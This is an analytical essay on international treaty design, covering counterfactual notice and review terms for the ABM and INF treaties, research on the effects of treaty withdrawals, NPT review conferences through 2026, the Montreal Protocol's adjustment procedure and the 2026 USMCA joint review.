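If the ABM Treaty had required two years' notice, as the Washington Naval Treaty did, the United States could not have left until December 2003. That would have delayed construction in Alaska by eighteen months, but Bush would still have been president. Two years' notice would have mattered more for the INF Treaty. Trump's notice would have run until February 2, 2021, thirteen days after Biden took office, and Biden could have revoked it. But by then both countries would have spent two years developing missiles under their suspensions.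 A longer notice period would have kept the limits in force only if the treaty had also restricted suspension, and the United States is very unlikely to have accepted a restriction that bound it while Russia violated the treaty.

A required conference would probably not have saved the ABM Treaty, because Bush and Putin had already discussed it repeatedly and understood each other's position. The INF parties also had a forum, but they only traded accusations there. A conference could have helped them if the treaty had also obliged each side to let the other examine a disputed weapon and its test records. Putin's offer in 2020 suggests that such an exchange might have been possible, although he made it only after the treaty had ended.

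If the ABM and INF treaties had been given fixed terms, the parties would have had to make decisions about them at particular times. The dates below show when, based on the terms of two other treaties.

| Borrowed term | ABM Treaty decisions | INF Treaty decisions |
|---|---|---|
| START I: 15 years, then extensions of five | October 1987, 1992, 1997 and 2002 | June 2003, 2008, 2013 and 2018 |
| NPT: 25 years, then a decision on extension | October 1997 | June 2013 |

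If the ABM Treaty had used START I's duration terms, it would first have come up for renewal in 1987, when the Krasnoyarsk radar was unfinished and Reagan was committed to defenses in space. Reagan could have let it lapse without citing any extraordinary events. Even if the parties had renewed it every time before 2002, it would have expired that October, only four months after it actually ended, unless Bush agreed to another extension.

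If the INF Treaty had been due to expire in June 2008, Russia might have left openly instead of cheating. By then it had been complaining about the ban for three years, and American officials believe it first flew the 9M729 missile at about that time. Russia could have withdrawn on six months' notice, but it would have been blamed for ending a popular treaty. Letting the treaty expire would have drawn less blame. Europe would have lost the ban about eleven years earlier, but NATO would have known it was gone.

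Stronger reviews offered the best chance of a different outcome, though they would have needed different powers in each treaty. The ABM review of 1993 identified the right problems, and the commission negotiated answers to them, but it lacked a power of adjustment, which would have let the two governments change technical limits without new ratification. With that power, the 1997 dividing line could have taken effect at once. But the power would not have settled the dispute over a nationwide defense, and the Senate might have refused to approve a treaty that gave it away.

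The INF Treaty could have provided for inspections that lasted as long as its ban. The original inspections covered declared sites and the Votkinsk factory, which made ballistic missiles, so extending them unchanged would probably not have detected a new cruise missile from another factory. Inspectors would also have needed access to suspect sites and test ranges. A regular review might have shown this before 2001, while relations were still good enough to negotiate the change. It could not have brought in China, which was not a party to the treaty and did not want to take part.

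## What withdrawals do to later cooperation

The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty in 2019 raised fears that other agreements would unravel. One case cannot show whether leaving a treaty harms cooperation elsewhere, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had stayed. Political scientists have therefore collected records of hundreds of withdrawals and looked for patterns.

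### How often states leave

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) uses the UN's published treaty records, which list when states joined and left treaties with three or more parties. From 1945 to 2010, there were 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 such treaties and 572 unilateral exits, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. Schmidt counted an exit as unilateral only if one state left while others stayed bound. The records list 1,430 withdrawals in all, but many were coordinated. For example, the members of the Warsaw Pact dissolved it together in 1991, and states left the old GATT as they joined the WTO.

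Helfer's count, which covers a slightly shorter period, 1945 to 2004, reached 1,547 withdrawals because he included purely administrative exits. He left out treaties with no exit clause and notices that governments later revoked. Only 3.5 percent of the treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member through withdrawal. The share was 14 percent for treaties from the late 1940s, which suggests that some governments were leaving outdated commitments.

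Bang-Jensen searched a century of publicly registered treaties for the University of Washington dissertation *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* and found more than 4,800 withdrawals. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted departures from organizations instead of treaties. They included only organizations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings.

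| Study | What counts as an exit | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | One state leaves a multilateral treaty while others stay bound | 1945–2010 | 572 |
| Helfer | Any withdrawal from a multilateral treaty with an exit clause | 1945–2004 | 1,547 |
| Bang-Jensen | Withdrawals found in the UN archive of registered treaties | 1919–2019 | More than 4,800 |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | A member voluntarily leaves a formal international organization | 1914–2022 | 387 |

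None of these totals is wrong, but a claim that exit is common or rare means little without a definition of exit. Studies agree more on the trend. Helfer found that withdrawals had held steady or fallen slightly relative to the growing total of ratifications, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no recent increase in departures from organizations.

### Which states leave

According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, governments mostly leave organizations as a last attempt to change them. Withdrawal is more likely when a country's preferences have moved away from the other members' and when its power is declining. A declining country expects less influence later, so it has reason to press for change now. By some calculations, governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, the United States announced it would quit the Universal Postal Union, won lower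 costs and revoked its notice before the waiting period ended.

Bang-Jensen found that the countries most prone to leaving treaties included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are also among the most committed to international cooperation. Some of their exits reflected progress. States with strong protections for women and workers were more likely to abandon early labor conventions that kept women out of certain jobs in the name of protecting them. Nationalist and populist governments were not consistently more likely to leave treaties.

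Studies have reached different results on whether demanding agreements lead members to leave. Bang-Jensen found more exits from treaties that were precise or gave authority to an outside body, while von Borzyskowski and Vabulas did not find more exits from organizations with more authority. Both results could be correct, since one concerns treaties and the other organizations.

### How the remaining members respond

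Schmidt mainly asked whether governments make fewer agreements with a state after it leaves a treaty. For each government and year, he counted the newly ratified treaties that the departing state already belonged to. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined. Schmidt then compared the counts for members of the treaty the state had left with those for non-members.

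This method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change among members and subtracts the change among non-members. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a worldwide slowdown in treaty-making, cancels out. In Schmidt's illustration, members ratify an average of 1.5 treaties with the departing state before it leaves and 0.5 afterward, while non-members go from 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect is:

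(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5

For every two members, then, one treaty goes unratified that would otherwise have gained a party.

The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the exit. Schmidt therefore matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar records over the previous four years, including treaties and trade with the departing state, military and economic power, and level of democracy. He also limited the main analysis to the first exit from each treaty, because after one state leaves, the others may expect more departures and adjust in advance. This left 222 cases.

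Members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state in the seven years after exit, according to the published article and Schmidt's abstract. A conference draft converts this percentage into a number of ratifications. The roughly 25 members of an average treaty would otherwise have made 368 such ratifications between them over seven years, and the estimate implies 29 fewer, or little more than one per member.

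Schmidt found no significant change among non-members. This is hard to explain if leaving a treaty gives a state a general reputation for unreliability, because withdrawals are public and non-members can see them too. He argues that governments react mainly to their own experience of a broken commitment. To test whether exit was just a symptom of relations that were already getting worse, he repeated the main analysis as though each exit had happened two years earlier. He found no significant drop before the real date.

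The numbers don't fully support his explanation. Non-members may have noticed the exit but judged it irrelevant to the treaties they cared about, which would still be a kind of reputation, though a narrower one. The measure is also indirect, because a government may stay out of a large treaty for many reasons besides its opinion of one party. The effect on agreements negotiated directly between two governments could therefore be quite different.

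Almost all of the 222 exits in the study were lawful. Only two violated the treaty's notice rules. In one of them, China left the International Rice Commission with no notice when six months' was required. Remaining members therefore cooperated less even after lawful exits, so an exit clause apparently does not stop them from resenting a withdrawal.

Schmidt found larger effects when the departing state was a major power, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the state was leaving an international organization. After exits from economic or security treaties, members also ratified fewer human rights and environmental agreements with the departing state. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on agreements about other subjects. But 121 of the 222 exits involved economic treaties and only nine involved security treaties, so the finding for economic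 and security treaties mostly reflects economic ones.

To study security cooperation, Schmidt used the case of France, which in 1966 left the NATO agreement governing allied forces on members' territory. President Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations, but senior American and West German officials still pressed for harsher terms in the talks that followed. Until 1970, NATO members joined fewer treaties with France than comparable non-members did, but the gap had closed by 1972. The Soviet Union responded to the withdrawal by offering France a treaty.

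*Exit from International Organizations* (2025), a book by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reports that states leaving economic organizations suffered limited material consequences on average. It also reports, as Schmidt does, that other states became less likely to sign later treaties with them. According to the book, the departing states also had a lower chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

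### Whether others follow

Schmidt set aside later exits because earlier work by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had found that one departure makes others more likely. In their 2026 brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas now describe most exits as isolated events and see contagion mainly after an economically or politically powerful state leaves. Clusters often have another cause, such as a budget cut that leads one country to leave several organizations, or a decision that angers several members at once, like the international ban on commercial whaling agreed in 1982.

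The UN Industrial Development Organization reformed after one withdrawal and lost more members after another. The United States, which supplied a quarter of the budget, announced its exit in 1995. The organization cut staff and restructured, and those reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Britain then left in 2012, and eight more countries left by 2017. They may have been following Britain's example or looking for savings at the same time.

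### When an organization dies

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tracked 532 international organizations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organization as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, unless another body absorbed or replaced it. By this definition, 136 died. They then estimated how the risk of death changed in the year after a withdrawal, allowing for differences in size, region and subject.

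An ordinary member's exit made no significant difference to the risk that an organization would fail, and neither did the number or share of members leaving. A founding member's exit made that risk an estimated five times as high, although the margin of error runs from roughly 1.4 times to 20. Founders may also leave because an organization is already failing, in which case their exit is a symptom of that failure. For example, the Soviet bloc states' exit from the Warsaw Pact did not cause the end of the Cold War.

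Their earlier conference draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that an organization's risk of death was about three times as high when a third of its members left as when few or none did. The published paper excluded two organizations that were in the draft, the Central Treaty Organization and the G3, which lost 75 and 33 percent of their members in the year they died. Both had so few members that the withdrawals and the deaths were practically the same event. Removing these two cases probably explains much of the change in the findings.

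Oddly, organizations in the 2024 paper seemed less likely to die after losing an economically powerful member. The estimated risk in the following year is practically zero, but a figure that extreme usually means that no organization in the data died at that point, so it is weak evidence that such exits help. Still, only five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member later died. Some carried out reforms, and others got the member back. The share of all departing states that returned was 40 percent in the 2024 paper and about half in the 2026 brief.

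Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report that the United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and that none of them ceased to exist. That count appears to omit the International Tin Council, which their paper discusses separately. The Council's treaty expired in 1982, and the United States and Brazil, both founding members, did not sign the next one. By 1985 the Council could no longer support the price of tin, and it ceased to exist in 1990. New technology and production by outsiders had already weakened the cartel, but the treaty's end date let two important members leave without giving notice of withdrawal.

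### The American exits of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO). A year later, he ordered withdrawal from a much longer list of agreements and organizations.

| Body | Notice or announcement | Takes effect | Earlier US exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | January 22, 2025 | January 22, 2026 | Gave notice in 2020, revoked it in 2021 |
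| Paris Agreement | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 | Left in November 2020, returned in February 2021 |
| UNESCO | July 2025 | December 31, 2026 | Announced exit in 1983, returned in 2003; left in 2018, returned in 2023 |
| 66 international bodies | January 7, 2026 | Varies with each body's rules | Varies |

The list of 66 is less sweeping than it looks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations and that only a handful of them, including the International Tropical Timber Organization, are on the list. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are forums, funds or coalitions. Some of the UN bodies listed have no member states, including the UN University, which published the brief. The United States is staying in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the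 largest share of votes.

The list includes the 1992 UN climate convention, under which governments negotiated the Paris Agreement. Only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement, so once withdrawal from the convention takes effect, a future president would have to rejoin both. Rejoining the Paris Agreement in 2021 took a single notice and a thirty-day wait.

These exits fit the earlier pattern in some ways. The United States had moved away from other members on climate and health policy, and it has a record of leaving and coming back. The risk that other states will follow is greater than usual because the United States is so powerful. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would also leave the WHO. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, still considers a cascade of withdrawals unlikely and expects the Paris Agreement to continue.

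The findings on survival give conflicting predictions for the WHO and UNESCO. The United States was a founding member of both, which suggests a higher risk that the organizations will end, but it is also the largest economy, which suggests a lower one. UNESCO has already survived two American departures. At the WHO, the remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, four months after the American notice of withdrawal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suspect that this might have been impossible if the United States had taken part in the negotiations, although the agreement covers fewer countries as a result and the WHO has lost a large source of money and expertise.

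Schmidt's results imply a larger-than-average loss of later cooperation, since a major power is leaving very large treaties. This loss will be hard to measure because nearly every state belongs to the WHO and the Paris Agreement, so there are almost no non-members to compare with.

### Treaties missing from the evidence

Governments choose which treaties to leave, and they have reason to avoid exits that would provoke severe retaliation. The average damage from past withdrawals therefore probably understates the damage from leaving a treaty that other members value highly. Schmidt's records also omit governments that stop complying without giving notice, which may damage relations more than a lawful exit does.

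Schmidt's data include 244 security treaties but only nine first exits from them, too few for firm conclusions. Members may stay because they value these treaties more than other kinds, or because they have learned to violate them quietly.

Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties because the records often do not show which side ended the treaty, or whether both agreed to, and because either government could have caused a later fall in cooperation. His study therefore omits the ABM and INF treaties. The outcomes after those two treaties ended differ too much to show how withdrawing from a bilateral treaty affects later cooperation. New START followed the end of the ABM Treaty, but no new arms treaty has followed the end of the INF Treaty, and the invasion of Ukraine makes it impossible to say how much of that failure is due to the withdrawal.

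## What periodic review can and cannot do

Scheduled reviews are a less drastic way to change a treaty's terms than withdrawal, but what they achieve depends on what the parties are allowed to decide there. At a review conference of the NPT, governments can only make political promises. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, they can change the limits for every member without new ratification. The USMCA's joint review is a sunset review, in which the three governments decide whether to extend the agreement.

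### The NPT conferences

The NPT's members meet for about four weeks every five years. They review the treaty's provisions and try to agree on a final document that assesses the past five years and sets tasks for the next five. As with the ABM Treaty's reviews, the treaty stays in force whatever they conclude.

The rules of procedure allow the final document to be adopted by a two-thirds vote once every effort at consensus has failed. No conference has used this power. A text that the nuclear powers had voted against would put little pressure on them, so the parties treat consensus as required, and any one of the 191 parties can block the document.

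| Conference | Agreed review document? | Main achievement or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | General support for the treaty, in a text largely written by the conference president |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1985 | Yes | The text recorded a continuing disagreement about a test ban |
| 1990 | No | A test ban |
| 1995 | No | Disarmament, though the parties agreed on the extension package |
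| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps toward disarmament |
| 2005 | No | The agenda and the standing of earlier promises |
| 2010 | Yes | A plan of 64 actions |
| 2015 | No | A conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran's nuclear program |

The 2000 document was the most ambitious. In it, the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and its thirteen steps included bringing START II into force and preserving the ABM Treaty. Both treaties had been abandoned by the summer of 2002. At the 2005 conference, the Bush administration would not reaffirm the steps, and delegates spent much of their time arguing over the agenda.

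In 2010 the parties agreed to hold a meeting in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but it never took place. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a text that would have had the UN Secretary-General call the meeting by March 2016. Arab governments then took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough. The Assembly started a series of conferences in 2019, which Israel and the United States have not attended.

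### The failure of May 2026

The eleventh NPT review conference ended on May 22, 2026, without an agreed document. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had circulated a first draft early to leave more time for negotiation. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight, and that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments about their own weapons.

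The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the negotiators deleted or weakened, including a reference to a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. Negotiators also removed paragraphs on North Korea and on the Ukrainian power plant at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected to them.

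The main remaining dispute was over a paragraph that expressed concern about breaches of inspection agreements and added that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. The disputed sentence would have created no new duty, since Iran had already given up nuclear weapons by joining the treaty, so the argument was about which government the document would blame.

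Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made its opponents object in public. He chose not to, saying he wanted to stay neutral. Elbahtimy adds that the diluted text had left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to its fate.

The failure also blocked a small reform of the review process. Under the draft, the nuclear powers would have discussed their national reports with the other members in person at the next conference. The United States proposed adopting the section on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan agreed. China and Russia objected, with China arguing that nobody should pick out one part of a package. The proposal failed for lack of consensus. The next conference will meet in 2031 under the existing procedure.

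Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed afterward that the treaty's legal obligations remained. The American delegate suggested that the conferences might have lost their relevance. Elbahtimy argues that the treaty needs agreed documents because its strength depends on governments' continued political support. That is plausible, but the harm from failing to agree on them is hard to detect so far. The failure in 2005 did not prevent agreement in 2010, and by the 2026 conference no party besides North Korea had left the treaty.

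### Whether permanence cost non-nuclear states their leverage

Opponents of extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely warned in 1995 that the nuclear powers would have less reason to disarm once the treaty could no longer expire. The record of review conferences is too short to show that permanence made agreement less likely. Four of the six conferences since then have failed, compared with two of the four before 1995. If every conference had an even chance of success, two or fewer of six would succeed about a third of the time.

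The 1990 conference is a better test of the leverage argument. The decision on extension was only five years away, and Mexico and other non-nuclear states pressed hard for a ban on nuclear tests. The United States and Britain would not commit to one, and the conference failed. The nuclear powers made concessions on testing only as the 1995 vote approached, and negotiators completed a test-ban treaty in 1996. The end date thus seems to have given non-nuclear states leverage for a year or two, not for the whole 25-year term. It also did not secure ratification by the United States and China, which have only signed the test ban, and the treaty is still not in force.

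The nuclear powers made their most explicit promise to disarm in 2000, when non-nuclear states could no longer withhold an extension of the treaty. They kept few of the steps that went with it, but their record under the fixed term was also poor. According to figures Malaysia's delegate gave in 1995, the five arsenals had grown slightly over the treaty's first 25 years. Since then, the world total has fallen to about 12,000 warheads. The end of the Cold War explains most of that decline, so it doesn't support the case for permanence, but it does count against the prediction that permanence would remove the motivation to disarm.

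If the parties had adopted Indonesia's plan for rolling 25-year periods, the first period would have ended in 2020. Non-nuclear states could then have asked for concessions in return for letting the treaty continue, though a threat to end it would have been hard to believe. Such a threat also would not have settled the disputes of 2022 and 2026, in which Russia and Iran refused to let the conference criticize them.

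Non-nuclear states have therefore probably lost one modest bargaining opportunity so far because the treaty is permanent. Many of them looked for influence elsewhere. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons outright, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### How the Montreal Protocol adjusts its limits

The original Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Its negotiators knew this cut might be too small or too large. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but had not yet established its cause.

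Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess its limits on ozone-depleting substances at least every four years, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts. One panel studies the atmosphere, another studies the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third studies substitutes and their cost. The panels report what they find and what is feasible, and the governments decide what to do.

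Article 2 gives the parties a power of adjustment, which lets them change the amounts and deadlines for chemicals the treaty already covers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they may vote. Adoption requires two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.
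4. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the depositary has circulated it. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government that voted against it may not opt out.

The double majority lets either developed or developing countries block a change that the other group wants. The treaty has roughly 50 developed countries, so if all of them voted, about 25 could block a change that every developing country wanted. The 1987 text instead required the two-thirds majority to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favored the largest users. The parties replaced that rule in an amendment agreed in 1990.

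The first scientific assessment, in 1989, found that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double even if every country met the original limits. The parties responded in 1990 by replacing the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. After the next assessment found ozone loss outside the polar regions in spring and summer, they moved the deadline for developed countries to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

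The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, each time by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a government that expected to lose one had reason to settle. In 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less harmful substitute for CFCs, by about ten years. The 2018 adjustment relaxed the controls, allowing developed countries to keep using small quantities of HCFCs for a few purposes, including some fire-protection equipment.

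Harstad's model implies that a treaty should be permanent if its limits can be tied to events that everyone can verify. The Montreal Protocol comes close to this design, although its parties decide on each change instead of applying a formula. It also avoided much of the hold-up problem, because companies that had invested in substitutes for CFCs gained from each tightening as their customers lost the option of using CFCs.

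### Why amendments still need ratification

An adjustment can't add a chemical to the treaty or create a new kind of duty. Either change requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have adopted five amendments, in 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016.

At their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used both adjustment and amendment. The adjustment that moved the CFC deadline to 1996 bound all of them within ten months. The amendment that first limited HCFCs took effect in June 1994, but only for the countries that had ratified it. It took until 2014 for every party to accept all four amendments of the 1990s.

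The 2016 amendment, agreed in Kigali, limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do almost no harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States took six years to ratify the amendment. A government that joined the treaty in 1987 to protect the ozone layer had not agreed to restrict chemicals for their effect on the climate. Ratification gives its legislature a say when the treaty's purpose widens in this way.

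Even within the existing scope, legislatures and courts may resist rules made at international meetings. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that exemptions the parties had agreed for the pesticide methyl bromide were not law that American courts could enforce. It warned that treating such decisions as law would raise serious constitutional questions, since neither Congress nor the Senate had approved them. The case suggests why a parliament might want a treaty to state exactly how far the power to adjust goes, although it did not concern an adjustment.

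Other treaties limit this power by letting governments opt out of changes. Members of the International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but a member that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. A party to the Montreal Protocol can avoid an adjustment only by leaving the treaty, which requires a year's notice, and none has done so.

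The parties also use independent scientific measurements, which can reveal production that a government hides by falsifying its report. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

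The treaty succeeded partly for reasons other than its adjustment procedure. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were affordable, and a fund paid developing countries' extra costs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. If substitutes had been much more expensive, the parties could have used the procedure to postpone deadlines, or not used it at all.

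### How the USMCA's sunset review works

The first Trump administration wanted the successor to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to expire after five years unless the governments renewed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), an American trade official argued that agreements would otherwise become outdated, because it takes considerable political pressure to get countries to revise them. Canada and Mexico replied that a five-year limit would discourage investment. The three governments settled on a sixteen-year term with a review after six years, the first clause of its kind in an American free trade agreement.

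Article 34.7 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, reprinted in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), sets out the review procedure. The agreement took effect on July 1, 2020, and ends after sixteen years unless all three governments confirm that they want to continue it. On the sixth anniversary, a commission of their trade ministers reviews how the agreement is working and considers any recommendations that governments submitted at least a month beforehand. Each country then confirms in writing, through its head of government, whether it wants to extend the term.

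If all three confirm, the extension is automatic, and they hold the next review within six years. If any of them declines, the commission must hold a review every year until the agreement expires. The three leaders can still extend it at any time by confirming in writing. A country can also leave on six months' notice, and the agreement then continues between the other two.

US law also requires the Trade Representative to invite public comments, hold a hearing and report to Congress at least 180 days before a six-year review. The current Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, briefed two committees behind closed doors in December 2025, but some members of Congress also wanted a written report.

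### What happened on July 1, 2026, and afterward

The commission met by video on July 1, 2026. Canada and Mexico supported an extension, but the United States would not renew the agreement "in its current form". In a statement reproduced in *Trump Administration Decides Not To Extend USMCA for Another Term* (2026), Greer cited the agreement's shortcomings and American trade deficits with both partners. Every right and duty in the agreement remained in force, as White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) stresses.

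The United States had already begun negotiating with Mexico separately. The two countries held talks in May, June and July. The May and June rounds covered subjects such as steel and the rules of origin for cars, which set how much of a car must come from North America to qualify for duty-free trade. In November the Mexican president, Claudia Sheinbaum, described the talks as "very far along" (Percival 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*).

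Canada walked out of talks with the United States in August. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the United States had tried to restrict Canada's trade agreements with other countries and insisted on steep tariffs on some vehicles. Greer disputed parts of his account. The United States then imposed 50 percent tariffs on a range of Canadian goods under a 1930 law against discrimination. Canada put tariffs on C$27.6 billion of American goods in September, and on September 29 the United States banned imports of some Canadian products, including alcohol and motorcycles.

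Percival (2026) notes in *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* that the August tariffs have no general exemption for goods that satisfy the USMCA's rules. Some of the trade the agreement was meant to free therefore faced heavy duties while the agreement was still in force. President Trump also threatened to double the tariff on Canadian vehicles to 50 percent on January 1, 2027.

By the end of September, the three USMCA governments had not announced a date or format for the first annual review. At the start of December, Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator, warned that the United States might not accept fully tariff-free trade again. Her predecessor, Steve Verheul, thought an interim deal was dangerous because any tariffs Canada accepted in it would be hard to remove in later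 USMCA talks.

### How long an extension would have lasted

Accounts of the USMCA's review clause differ on when an extended agreement would end. Steptoe's *North American Trade at a Crossroads on the Deadline of USMCA Review* (2026) gives 2042, sixteen years after the review. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico expresses intent to renew USMCA through 2042* reports that Mexico and Canada asked for renewal until that year. But Center Forward's *USMCA's First Major Review* says the new sixteen-year term begins in 2036, which would take the agreement to 2052.

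The third paragraph of Article 34.7 provides that "the term of this Agreement shall be automatically extended for another 16 years", without naming an end year. Since the current term ends in 2036, the most natural reading is that the extended term would end in 2052. An extension to 2042 would add only six years.

The case for 2042 rests on the first paragraph, where the parties confirm that they want a "new 16-year term", which could start on the day they confirm it. This reading also works better with regular reviews. If the governments had renewed in 2026 and again in 2032, the agreement would run to 2048 under this reading, but to 2068 if each renewal added sixteen years to the end. Two of the parties reportedly had 2042 in mind, which matters because a shared understanding among the parties would count in interpreting the clause under general treaty law. The United States has not had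 to take a position. The difference between the two readings will shrink if the parties wait, since an extension in July 2035 would last until 2051 or 2052.

### Learning or bargaining pressure

Supporters of the clause expected governments to learn from six years of trade and update the agreement. Robert Lighthizer, who negotiated it for the United States, contrasted it with "eternal" agreements that Congress never looked at again. To some extent they did learn, as companies described their experience at the hearing and in public comments, and the talks with Mexico covered rules of origin, the subject of the 2023 car parts ruling against the United States.

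Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) calls the review a procedural success but a missed opportunity, because tariffs, migration and drug trafficking crowded out improvements to the agreement. It recommends that governments prepare technical updates throughout the six years and handle wider disputes through other channels. This would suit Canada and Mexico, but a government with more bargaining power has little reason to keep the subjects apart, and Article 34.7 does not require it to.

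In *The United States Has Opted Not to Extend the USMCA*, Juan Carlos Baker, a former Mexican deputy trade minister, thinks the United States preferred leverage to certainty. In the same publication, Marroquin Bitar (2026) expects the decision to deter companies from building factories. Harstad's model predicts this loss when investors cannot tell what terms will follow. The loss is still a forecast, and the tariffs will make it hard to measure how much of any lost investment is due to the review.

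The review date by itself put only moderate pressure on Canada and Mexico. If a government values next year's dollar at 90 cents, a loss that begins in ten years counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, as much as the same loss today. With three years left, the figure will be 73 percent. The loss from a withdrawal on six months' notice already counts for about 95 percent, though the threat to withdraw is less believable. *USMCA Review and Extension Predictions* (2026) said in April that Trump was unlikely to withdraw because the stock market would probably fall. It suggested that Canada and Mexico could wait, even until after the 2028 presidential election.

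The tariffs made waiting much more expensive for Canada. *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026) reports that in November Canada's negotiators urged the government to seek a deal soon instead of enduring Trump's last two years in office. Most of the pressure on Canada therefore came from measures the United States could have taken without a sunset review. Trump had also used tariffs and threats of withdrawal to renegotiate NAFTA, which had no end date.

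The USMCA's review clause made it easier for the United States to apply pressure. Under NAFTA, Trump had to threaten to end the agreement, which alarmed American companies and members of Congress. In 2026 the United States only had to withhold its confirmation that it wanted to extend the USMCA, and the agreement stayed in force. It can do the same every year until 2036 with little immediate harm to itself, while the approaching end date worries its more dependent partners. *Trump Administration Decides Not To Extend USMCA for Another Term* gives this as a reason to doubt that the administration will soon change its mind.

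### Vetoes, defaults and information

| | NPT conference | Montreal Protocol assessment | USMCA joint review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties can decide | Political promises | Binding limits on chemicals already covered | Whether to extend the agreement |
| Decision rule | Consensus in practice | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups | All three heads of government |
| If they cannot agree | The treaty continues unchanged | Existing limits and deadlines continue | Yearly reviews, then expiry in 2036 |
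| Main source of information | Governments' reports and international inspectors | Independent expert panels | Governments, companies and public hearings |

When every party has a veto, the party that least minds failure to agree has the strongest position. If an NPT conference fails, the nuclear powers keep their arsenals and make no new promises, so they lose little by refusing. If the USMCA's members never agree to extend it, the agreement ends, which would hurt Canada and Mexico more than the United States. Under the Montreal Protocol, existing limits stay in place unless the parties decide otherwise, which favors governments that want no further cuts, but enough of the other parties can outvote them. The power to adjust limits would be much less useful if it required unanimity.

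Better information helps only if the parties can act on it. International inspectors had found Iran in breach of its obligations, yet the NPT conference could not agree even to mention this. The ozone panels had more influence partly because they measured a danger common to all countries, and the parties could adopt an adjustment without accusing anyone. At the USMCA review, no independent body assessed the agreement for all three governments, so each relied on its own account of who had gained.

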